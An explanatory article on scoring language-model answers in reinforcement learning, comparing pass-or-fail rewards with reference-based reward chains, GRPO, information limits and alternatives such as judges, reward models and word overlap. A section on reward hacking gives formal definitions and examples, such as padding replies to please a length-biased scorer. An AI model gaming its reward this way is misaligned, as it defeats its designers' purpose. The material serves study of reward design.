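# Reward chains and single final rewards in training language models on open-ended tasks

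## What is a single final reward, and what is a reward chain?

A single final reward and a reward chain are two ways of scoring a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a checking program or a second model gives it a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. A single final reward is one score for the finished answer, usually pass or fail. A reward chain is an ordered list of checkable items from a good answer to the same question. A new answer's score depends on how many of those items it contains and on their order.

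Pass-or-fail rewards have worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. They fit poorly with advice, explanations and essays, which have no such result to check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues at Huawei and the City University of Hong Kong proposed the reward chain for these tasks in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

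### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the pass-or-fail method was used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each step, the model wrote 16 complete answers, called rollouts, to each of 32 questions, called prompts, for a total of 512. It chose words with enough randomness that the 16 rollouts differed. A verifier, the program or model that checks a rollout and issues its reward, then tested the final answer. For a mathematics problem, it compared the model's boxed answer with the known solution, and for a programming problem, it ran the model's code against prepared tests. A second reward of equal weight went to rollouts that kept their reasoning inside a marked block. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition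 for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the company's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

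where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 rollouts out of 16 pass, and that a pass earns 1 and a fail 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the passing rollouts more probable and the failing ones less so, and the size of the advantage sets how strongly. Two brakes keep the change small: a cap on how far one update can usefully shift the probability of any word, and a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

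The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate at every point of an answer how much reward is still to come. GRPO omits that network, which saves memory and computation but also removes the estimates for individual points. Instead, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as broadcasting one number uniformly across the response. Rollouts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run could reach 32,768 tokens, and 65,536 late in training. If a rollout makes a false start, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the false start gets the same positive advantage as the step that corrected it.

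### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Researchers call this arrangement reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the result automatically, and that check supplies the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 when the rollout's final answer is equivalent to the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every training prompt therefore needs a known answer that is definite enough for a program to find and compare. A mathematics problem with a numerical solution meets this condition. Code can meet it without a reference solution, since the tests define what counts as correct.

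Even in mathematics, the check takes some care. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly released family of language models, reports that models often ignored the requested answer format when solving competition problems. Scoring the same answers with a program that searched for the final answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised the reported scores by up to 10 points.

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no single result to check. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* that the quality of an answer also has several dimensions, and an answer can do well on some and badly on others. Their example is a request for a small interactive web application. Two programs with quite different code may both satisfy the user, while a third may look finished but do nothing when the user clicks a button.

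In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. They say a good reply should explain the risk, refuse the request, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. Such a reply has no final answer to check, so a designer who wants a pass-or-fail reward has to decide what counts as a pass. If a refusal is enough, a curt "no" earns as much as a reply with all four parts. If all four parts are required, a reply that lacks only the citation earns as little as one that goes along with the harmful request. Scoring each part separately distinguishes these replies, since the curt refusal has one of the four parts and the reply without a citation has three.

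### Reward hacking

Any reward stands in for what the designer wants, and a model can sometimes earn a high reward without doing what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward that training optimizes. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies (ways of behaving) in opposite orders. If J is the expected total reward, the policies π and π′ are such a pair when J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

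Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, this proxy reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, the reverse of the owner's ranking. Once the bedroom also earns reward, no such reversal is possible, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. Now suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the robot earns the same reward for each. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the owner values the first at 2.5 and the second at 3. A reward chain is also a list of things to cover, so adding items can prevent reversals, but even a complete list can cause them if the weights are wrong.

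Skalse and colleagues also proved that if all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, two rewards can avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant, and a model cannot learn from a constant reward. Hackability in this strict sense is therefore close to universal, so it cannot be used to predict whether a particular training run will go wrong. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a language model, a natural reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning. In everyday use the term is looser still and covers any way of gaining reward that fails the purpose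 the reward was meant to measure, such as padding every reply because the scorer favours long ones.

### The dot, the chain and the word "dense"

Jiang and colleagues call the checked final answer a "verifiable dot" and contrast it with their reward chain. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), starts from a reference answer, which is a good answer to the same prompt written by a person or a model. Another language model picks out keywords from the reference answer, and these short phrases are the links of the chain. During training, a rollout earns reward for containing the keywords in matching order, and a separate part of the score covers style, such as length and formatting. The four-part refusal shows why one might want a list, but the published method checks only for words that tend to accompany acts like refusing or explaining, not for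 the acts themselves.

Researchers often call a reward like this "dense" and a pass-or-fail reward "sparse". These terms combine three properties that can vary separately: how many levels the reward has, when the rollout receives it, and whether it depends on the order of the items.

The first two are easy to confuse, as *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows. Yang and colleagues trained a model to carry out long tasks at a computer's command line, with a reward equal to the number of automatic checks that the finished work passes, divided by 20. They call this a "dense process reward", which suggests that rewards arrive during the task, but they explain that "dense" refers to the range of values the score can take, and that the whole score arrives as one number on the last token. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that does change the timing, with a trained model scoring each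 reasoning step as it ends. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward, so early and late parts of one rollout can receive different advantages. Rewards also differ in whether order matters. The *T1* score depends only on how many checks pass, while a keyword chain can give two rollouts with identical keywords different scores depending on the order of the keywords.

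| Reward | Levels | When it arrives | Does the order of items count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit final reward | two | once, at the end | no |
| Check count of Yang and colleagues | many | once, at the end | no |
| Step rewards in *DeepSeekMath* | many | after each reasoning step | no list of items to match |
| Reward chain of Jiang and colleagues | many | once, at the end | yes, among keywords for the same key point |

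The published reward chain has more levels than a single final reward and adds sensitivity to order, but it also comes only after the rollout is finished. The scorer averages content and style into one number, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. Jiang and colleagues write that their method adds "token-level guidance" like that of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a keyword and the filler around it receive the same advantage, and training can distinguish them only by comparing many rollouts. The method does not reward each link as the model writes it, though the word "chain" may suggest that it does.

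### Two claims against the single dot

According to Jiang and colleagues, relying on a single final reward in open-ended tasks "often leads to inefficiency and reward hacking". These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

The charge of hacking is the less clear of the two. In its detailed discussion, the paper attributes hacking to reward models, which are networks that learn from human preferences to score whole answers, and it describes the checked answer in mathematics as a reliable signal. Similarly, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them hacked in large-scale training. It did use them for general requests, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because it feared the same problem. A reward model also gives one score at the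 end, but that score has many levels, so the hacking of reward models cannot show that *one-bit* rewards invite hacking. Evidence for that claim has to come from pass-or-fail training.

A single final reward is inefficient because each rollout takes computing time, while a pass-or-fail check returns at most one bit of information per rollout. Long tasks need a lot of computing time. Yang and colleagues, for example, report that a single batch of their command-line rollouts takes hundreds of hours of running time on isolated test machines.

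## How much can a model learn from one bit per answer?

A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one, and less when the result is easy to predict. In information theory, an event with probability q carries log2(1/q) bits when it happens, so rare events carry more than common ones. If a model passes on a prompt with probability p, a pass carries log2(1/p) bits and a fail log2(1/(1 − p)) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, called the entropy:

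H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

When a rollout passes with probability p = 0.5, the entropy of its result is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail and each failure carries only 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) proves that entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and calculates it for groups of eight rollouts. A group with four passes yields 1 bit per rollout, and a group with one pass yields 0.54 bits.

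The length of the rollout does not appear in the formula. A pass after 30,000 tokens carries no more than a pass after 30.

The totals are small even for large training runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts returned at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or two thirds of a megabyte, and the reward for format added at most the same amount. *sft v rl* (2025) reports a similar estimate by John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, in which training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each supplies at most 320,000 bits. Schulman compared this with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Even the smallest version of LoRA has about 3 million weights for a model with 8 billion, far more than are needed to store 320,000 bits. This would explain why LoRA can match full training when the reward is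 pass-or-fail.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO does not use all of the available information. If every rollout in a group passes, every reward equals the group's mean and no rollout gets a positive or negative advantage. The same happens if every rollout fails. The only force left on the model is then the penalty for drifting from its reference copy. With G independent rollouts, the chance that all pass is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G, so the share of useful groups is

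1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | Bits per rollout | Useful groups, G = 8 | Useful groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a 99% pass rate wastes as many groups as a 1% pass rate. Larger groups help, but at a low pass rate the useful share grows only in proportion to the number of rollouts per group. At p = 0.001, each group needs 693 rollouts for half of the groups to be useful.

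When only one rollout in a group passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 in a group of eight and +3.87 in a group of 16, compared with +1 for each passing rollout when half the group passes. The whole positive part of the update then comes from that one answer, including whatever was accidental in it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) derives a limit on the reliability of a simpler update, which weights each rollout by its reward without GRPO's comparison inside the group. In any direction in which the model's weights could move, the signal-to-noise ratio from one rollout is at most the square root of the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, the ratio is at most 0.1, so the software has to average at least about 100 rollouts before the signal is as large as the noise.

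### Which tokens earned the reward?

A fail also does not show where the rollout went wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic question. The reward makes that rollout less likely, but it does not show whether the model did the operations in the wrong order or miscalculated. The company compares this to learning chess by playing games without a coach, where the only feedback is who won. Identifying one token in a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 15 bits, but the reward provides only one, and the next rollout may go wrong somewhere else.

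Training can still sort good steps from bad ones. A bad step appears more often in rollouts that fail than in rollouts that pass, so its average advantage over many groups is negative. Learning this way is slow when a step has only a small effect. Suppose rollouts pass 60% of the time if the model checks its work and 50% if it does not. With 50 rollouts of each kind, the standard error of that difference is still about 10 percentage points, as large as the difference itself.

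A pass also does not distinguish one passing answer from another. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies earn the maximum pass-or-fail reward. A model that always writes the same correct answer earns as much as one that writes a hundred different correct answers. Dymetman uses this to explain a common side effect of RLVR, in which the model passes more often on a single attempt but the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts falls, sometimes below its level before training. In theory, the penalty for drift can prevent this by favouring the policy closest to the original model among all those that always pass.

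More rollouts cannot make up for distinctions that the reward leaves out. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a task in which a model draws a box around an object in a photograph and is scored by how much its box overlaps the true one. Two versions of the training turned this score into a pass or fail, with pass marks of 0.5 and 0.75, and a third used the full score. All three did about equally well by the loosest standard. By standards stricter than their own pass mark, the pass-or-fail versions did worse and levelled off as the number of rollouts grew, while the full-score version kept improving. The full-score version also used a different training algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reward that gives a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one the same score does not train the model to favor the second.

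### The comparison with pretraining

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn a little from every token of existing text by predicting it from the tokens before it. According to Thinking Machines, the amount a model can learn from a rollout grows with the rollout's length when the training method scores every token, while reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits regardless of length.

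In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 16 bits, but much of any text is predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it gets its one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses about a million tokens, or less than 0.000001 bits per token. Pretraining therefore provides tens of thousands to millions of times more information per token.

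The gap is widest on tasks that the model can hardly do. Suppose the right answer is a single token that the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. Showing it that answer carries 16.6 bits, while a pass-or-fail reward for its own guess carries 0.00018 bits on average. The reward for a correct guess would also carry 16.6 bits, but the model almost never guesses correctly. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, a model that starts from a very low pass rate spends most of its training where the reward carries almost no information. This is one reason to pretrain a model well before reinforcement learning and to choose problems that it already solves some of the time.

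Ord's figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and it may learn much less from either kind of training. Ord also notes that information varies in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum rarely does. Partial credit could raise the limit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Ord guesses that the shortage of bits will make models improve narrowly, with large gains on the skills that a company trains and few on the thousands that it does not.

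### Few bits, but about the right thing

The ceilings are hard to reconcile with how fast reinforcement learning can work. In one run by Thinking Machines, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems reached its final level in 70 steps, although a fresh copy then reached the same level in under 10 steps when a teacher model scored every token.

One explanation is that the bits in the two kinds of training carry different information. Pretraining teaches a model to predict everything about a text, including names, spelling and turns of phrase, and very little of that affects whether the answer to a problem is right. A verifier's bit carries only information about whether the answer is right. If the model already has most of the knowledge it needs, a small change in behaviour may be enough, and a few such bits can produce it. This would also explain why the gains are narrow,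 and why reinforcement learning cannot teach a language from scratch, which would take far more bits than it provides.

The explanation is plausible. If it is right, the ceilings still hold, but some tasks need so few bits that the ceilings don't limit learning. Its proponents cite the fact that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts tends to work less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning trains on every token. This is weak evidence about how useful a richer source of bits would be, because the model wrote those tokens itself. Fine-tuning provides no new information except which rollouts passed, and reinforcement learning gets that too, plus whatever it learns from the failures.

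The explanation also assumes that a passing answer is what the designer wants, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a known answer. In an open-ended task, the single bit from a pass-or-fail check may measure something only loosely related to quality.

### Measurements at low pass rates

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a pass-or-fail reward on tasks of very different difficulty. Their model generates videos, but they trained it with a version of GRPO, using groups of 16. In Maze, the video must show a valid path from start to goal. In FlowFree, it must connect pairs of coloured points with paths that do not overlap. After learning from example solutions, the model solved 66.1% of the mazes and 2.4% of the FlowFree puzzles. After 1,000 steps with the pass-or-fail reward, it solved 72.9% of the mazes but still only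 2.5% of the FlowFree puzzles.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with partial credit. In FlowFree, for example, it earned part of the reward for leaving the given points in place and part for filling the grid with valid colours. The model reached 7.9% on FlowFree and 72.2% on Maze. Partial credit helped where passes were rare and made no real difference where they were common, as the entropy formula would suggest.

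Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure on FlowFree to groups with no passes, but the average pass rate alone does not explain it. If every puzzle had a pass rate of 2.4%, about 32% of the groups would contain at least one pass, and 1,000 steps should have given the model something to learn from. The likely reason is that the puzzles vary in difficulty. If the model nearly always solves a few and never solves the rest, the average can be 2.4% while almost no group contains both passes and failures. For a given average, uneven pass rates always reduce the share of these mixed groups, so the table above overstates that share for any real set of prompts.

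Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, controlled the starting pass rate directly. In their first task, a model had to produce one particular movie quotation. They used the original models, copies trained to produce the quotation more often, and copies trained never to produce it. The main reward was close to pass-or-fail, with a deduction for extra words. The alternative gave partial credit based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation.

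With the pass-or-fail reward, a model that started at 3.5% made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then climbed to 99.9%. A smaller model that started at 0.48% reached 10.0% with the pass-or-fail reward and 48.8% with partial credit. But among the copies that already produced the quotation fairly often, partial credit led to fewer exact matches than the pass-or-fail reward did, probably because a close approximation earned almost as much reward as an exact match.

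The second task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many integer pairs satisfy an equation (the answer is 117). A correct answer earned 1. A second language model checked each finished rollout for five milestones, which earned partial credit of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones earned more so that the model being trained would not stop at the easy ones.

| Starting model | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Partial credit |
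|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jump to 92.2% shows how much a few more levels of reward can help when passes are rare. Clay and colleagues call this scorer a process reward model, but it gives a score only at the end, so the gain came from the extra levels, not from earlier feedback. This was a favourable case, because the researchers wrote the milestones for this one problem and tested the model on it.

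Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. But one model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training did not learn it with either reward. On the AIME problem, the model trained away from the answer never gave 117, although its average partial credit rose to about 0.6. The five milestones add up to exactly 0.6, which is also the score given to the near miss 118.

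The starting pass rate does not by itself determine the final one either. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised one model's pass rate on the quotation from 3.5% to 99.9%, and another model's pass rate on the AIME problem from 3.9% to 10.2%. The models and tasks both differed, so the cause is unclear, but the task may matter because a quotation is one fixed string, while a solution can go wrong in many ways.

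### Does feedback on every step need fewer examples?

A separate line of theory compares outcome supervision, which gives a single score at the end, with process supervision, which scores every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the two differ only modestly in how many examples they need.

Their learner has a fixed set of n recorded attempts, each with L steps, and knows only the total reward of each attempt. It looks for a reward for every possible step such that the steps in each attempt add up to the recorded total. It then fills in these estimates and runs any standard method that needs rewards for single steps. Let J(π) be the true expected reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) the expected reward according to the estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is, up to a constant,

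|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ L^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and C measures how well the recorded attempts cover what π does. For each situation and action, one divides how often π gets there by how often the recorded policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. The important point is that the error grows with a power of L and not exponentially.

This is surprising because errors on single steps can cancel. The estimates might assign step 2's credit to step 5 and still have the right total. But if many attempts pass through the same situation, with different beginnings and endings, misplaced credit will make the total wrong for some combinations. So estimates that get nearly all totals right must also be nearly right about the beginnings and endings.

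Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a learner given only total rewards needs a number of attempts proportional to L^4/ε² to come within ε of the best policy, where L is the number of steps. The known lower limit with step rewards is proportional to L^3/ε², so the difference is exactly one factor of L. For a solution with ten reasoning steps, this means ten times as many attempts, but if every token counts as a step, the factor can run into the thousands.

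These results rest on assumptions that RLVR for language models does not fit well. The recorded attempts must cover the situations that matter, the true reward must be among the candidates, and the final score must be the sum of the step rewards. The argument about beginnings and endings also requires different attempts to pass through the same situation. When a language model writes token by token, the situation is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole rollouts. Such ratios grow quickly with length. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely, the whole text becomes about 13,800 times as likely. The theorem still holds, but with C this large it guarantees very little.

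The assumption that the score is a sum matters even more. Ren and Xie also studied a score that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, like a combination lock with L dials that opens only when all of them are right. They proved that any method may need a number of attempts that grows as 2^L, or about a million for 20 steps. A learner that could see which dials were right would need only a few. A pass-or-fail check on a long calculation is closer to the lock than to a sum, though a model can notice and correct a mistake. Pretraining makes the lock much easier to open. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time passes about 12% of the time, whereas one that guesses between two options at each step passes about once in a million attempts.

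Jia and colleagues' theorem covers recorded data, but GRPO collects new rollouts. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a learner that collects its own data, where the amount of data needed again grows as a power of the number of steps. They also found an exception, which shows that learning from only a final reward can take far more attempts even when a task has just two steps. The reward in their example depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with a reward after each step, but exponentially in d with only a final reward.

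A rollout can also be divided into segments that are each graded pass or fail, which gives more feedback than one bit per rollout but less than a reward for every step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyses this case. Its guaranteed limit on how much reward the learner loses while learning grows exponentially with segment length, so dividing a task into more, shorter segments can make the limit much lower. The result does not apply directly to the published reward chain, which gives one number for the whole answer.

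## What stands in for a checkable answer in open-ended tasks?

A good answer to an open-ended question usually has to do several things at once. Suppose it must meet five requirements, and the model meets each with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Only 0.6^5 = 7.8% of rollouts then meet all five. Another 25.9% meet exactly four and 1% meet none, but a pass-or-fail reward gives both groups 0. That reward carries 0.39 bits of information on average, while a count of the requirements met would carry 2.16. Lowering the pass mark to three raises the pass rate to 68%, but an answer that meets three requirements then earns the same reward as one that meets all five. In practice, a model that understands the question will often meet several requirements together, so complete answers would probably be more common than 7.8%.

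Counting the requirements a response meets also requires a way to check each one, and no simple program can tell whether a paragraph explains a risk clearly. Researchers have tried replacing the program with a language model that compares answers, a network trained on human preferences, a count of shared words, the probabilities of the model being trained, or a list of criteria.

### Asking a model whether the answer matches

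The smallest change to RLVR is to have a language model, rather than a rule, decide whether an answer passes. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a rule could check the answers to only 60.3% of mathematics problems and 45.4% of questions from a wider range of subjects, all taken from real exams. Their judge model receives the question, a reference answer and the last line of the rollout. It outputs YES if the two answers match, and NO if they differ or the solution is unclear. The reward is either this verdict, scored as 1 or 0, or roughly the probability the judge assigns to YES, so an uncertain match might earn 0.6.

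The main drawback is having to run the judge on every rollout. Su and colleagues began with a judge of 72 billion weights, then trained one of 7 billion to reproduce its verdicts on 160,000 rollouts. They compared the small judge with a simple rule that checked whether the answer contained the reference text. On college-level questions from dozens of subjects, a model trained with the rule scored 26.3%, compared with 28.1% using the small judge's verdicts and 30.0% using its probabilities. The advantage of probabilities over verdicts is unreliable, because it disappeared in mathematics and, under a different training algorithm, on the college questions.

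The judge's advantage over the rule grew with more data. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the score on the college questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule and rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge. These figures may slightly overstate the judge's performance, because the small judge learned from the verdicts of the same 72-billion-weight model that graded the final test. In a later version published at the ACL conference, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that the method also works on seven benchmarks unlike the training data.

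This kind of judge accepts more wordings of an answer, but the answer still has to be the right one. The exam questions all had objective answers. Two good replies to someone considering a career change may have almost nothing in common, and a judge told to look for an exact match would fail at least one of them.

### Learning a score from human preferences

A learned reward model needs no reference answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, state the usual training loss. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the other, the loss is

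L = −E[log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))], with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ turns the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. For example, a lead of 2 points gives a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. The trained network takes only a prompt and a rollout, and returns a single number.

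A network trained on human comparisons can score an answer to any prompt, so it seems well suited to open-ended tasks. But the comparisons are expensive to collect, and the network also learns whatever else goes along with human approval, such as length. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that always picking the longer of two chatbot answers agrees with users' preferences 65.1% of the time. A network could therefore do much better than chance without learning anything about content.

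Reward models can also fail on tasks unlike those they learned from. Feng and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, using one reward model for everything. They did this with each of three reward models that score answers directly, and each time Qwen3-8B fell from 32% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It improved on a harder set of problems at the same time, so it more likely stopped giving its answers in a form that the GSM8K check could read than forgot its arithmetic.

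The three reward models also did poorly on conversation, where one would expect them to do best. All three lowered Llama-3.1-8B's conversation score, and only one raised Qwen3-8B's.

In Feng and colleagues' system, a language model chooses a scoring method for each prompt, and it can download a specialised reward model or write a checking program. With this system, the Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 60.5% to 73.6%, but its conversation score fell from 69.0 to 67.0. Choosing the right scorer helped most where a program could check the answer and did little for open-ended tasks.

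### Counting shared words

BLEU, a score from 2002 for judging machine translation, measures how many short runs of words an answer shares with a reference answer. Let p_n be the share of the rollout's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, c the length of the rollout and r the length of the reference. Then

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ w_n log p_n), for n = 1 to 4,

where the w_n are weights and BP is a penalty for short answers. BP is 1 if the rollout is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without it, a rollout could score well by containing only a few safe phrases. A rollout half as long as the reference has its score multiplied by 0.37.

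Researchers have long regarded BLEU as too crude for open-ended writing, because a good answer can use quite different words from the reference. Chang and colleagues tested this on nearly 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, using reference answers from other language models. With five references per prompt, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user preferred in 74.2% of pairs, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion weights. With a single reference, the rate was over 72% when a strong model wrote it but 60.9% when a very small model did, which is worse than picking the longer answer.

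They then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO, training on the 5,000 prompts where the original model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four instruction-following tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 |
| Imitation of the reference answers | 40.0 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 |

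BLEU came close to the reward model and was up to 48 times faster to compute. It may work this well partly because GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt. A BLEU score of 0.18 means little by itself, but if another rollout for the same prompt scores 0.10, the first is probably the better answer. BLEU predicted preferences poorly in mathematics, where the same result can be written in many ways.

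Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, got a much worse result from word overlap. They trained models with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest list of words that appear in the same order in both texts. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the training lowered the average rating from 3.59 to 3.37 for a model with 3 billion weights and from 3.21 to 2.62 for a smaller model.

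The two studies used different scores, models and prompts, but the references are a likely cause of the disagreement. Li and colleagues took their references from a Reddit forum, an older OpenAI model and documents such as web pages. When they trained the larger model to imitate these references, its rating dropped to 2.59. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, imitating the references raised the average score of all three models. Rewarding word overlap pulls a model towards the reference answer, so it can help only if the reference is better than what the model writes without it. The same concern applies to a reward chain, since its links also come from a reference answer.

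Li and colleagues' alternative was PrefBERT, a small network that reads the reference and the rollout together and returns a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 19,000 answers with human-style quality ratings s from 1 to 5, rescaled to (s − 1)/4. With only 150 million weights, it is small enough to run on every rollout. The larger language model scored 3.98 when trained with PrefBERT and 3.99 with a reward model about 20 times PrefBERT's size. The 3.99 may be inflated, because the larger reward model led to long-winded answers and GPT-4 tends to favour length. Unlike BLEU, PrefBERT can recognise a good answer that is worded differently from the reference, but it still needs a reference, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the ratings it learned from.

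### Using the model's own probabilities

Another approach measures how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after its own reasoning. Given a prompt x, the model writes its reasoning z and then an answer y. The software replaces y with the reference answer y* and computes the probability the model gives y*. Good reasoning should make y* more likely. This method requires no judge or reward model, and the calculation takes a single pass through the model, so it needs much less computing time than generating text.

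Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree and derive it from the pass-or-fail reward. If y* is the only correct answer, the expected pass-or-fail reward is

J = E_z E_y[1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = E_z[π(y* | x, z)],

where π(y* | x, z) is the probability of the reference answer given the prompt and the reasoning. The right-hand side is the VeriFree objective. If the reasoning leads to the correct answer with probability 0.3, a pass-or-fail check returns 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest. VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but the randomness of the final answer is gone, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this can only reduce the noise in the update.

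The derivation assumes that there is only one correct string. A program for checking mathematics would accept 8/5 and 1.6 as the same answer, but VeriFree counts only the probability of the form in the reference. In a test on mathematics problems, adding the equivalent forms improved results slightly. For an essay, there are far too many acceptable answers to list.

Long answers are a second difficulty, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has probability 0.9, a six-token answer has probability 0.53, while a 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, their largest model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with a trained judge. The two methods scored almost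 the same on the two smaller models.

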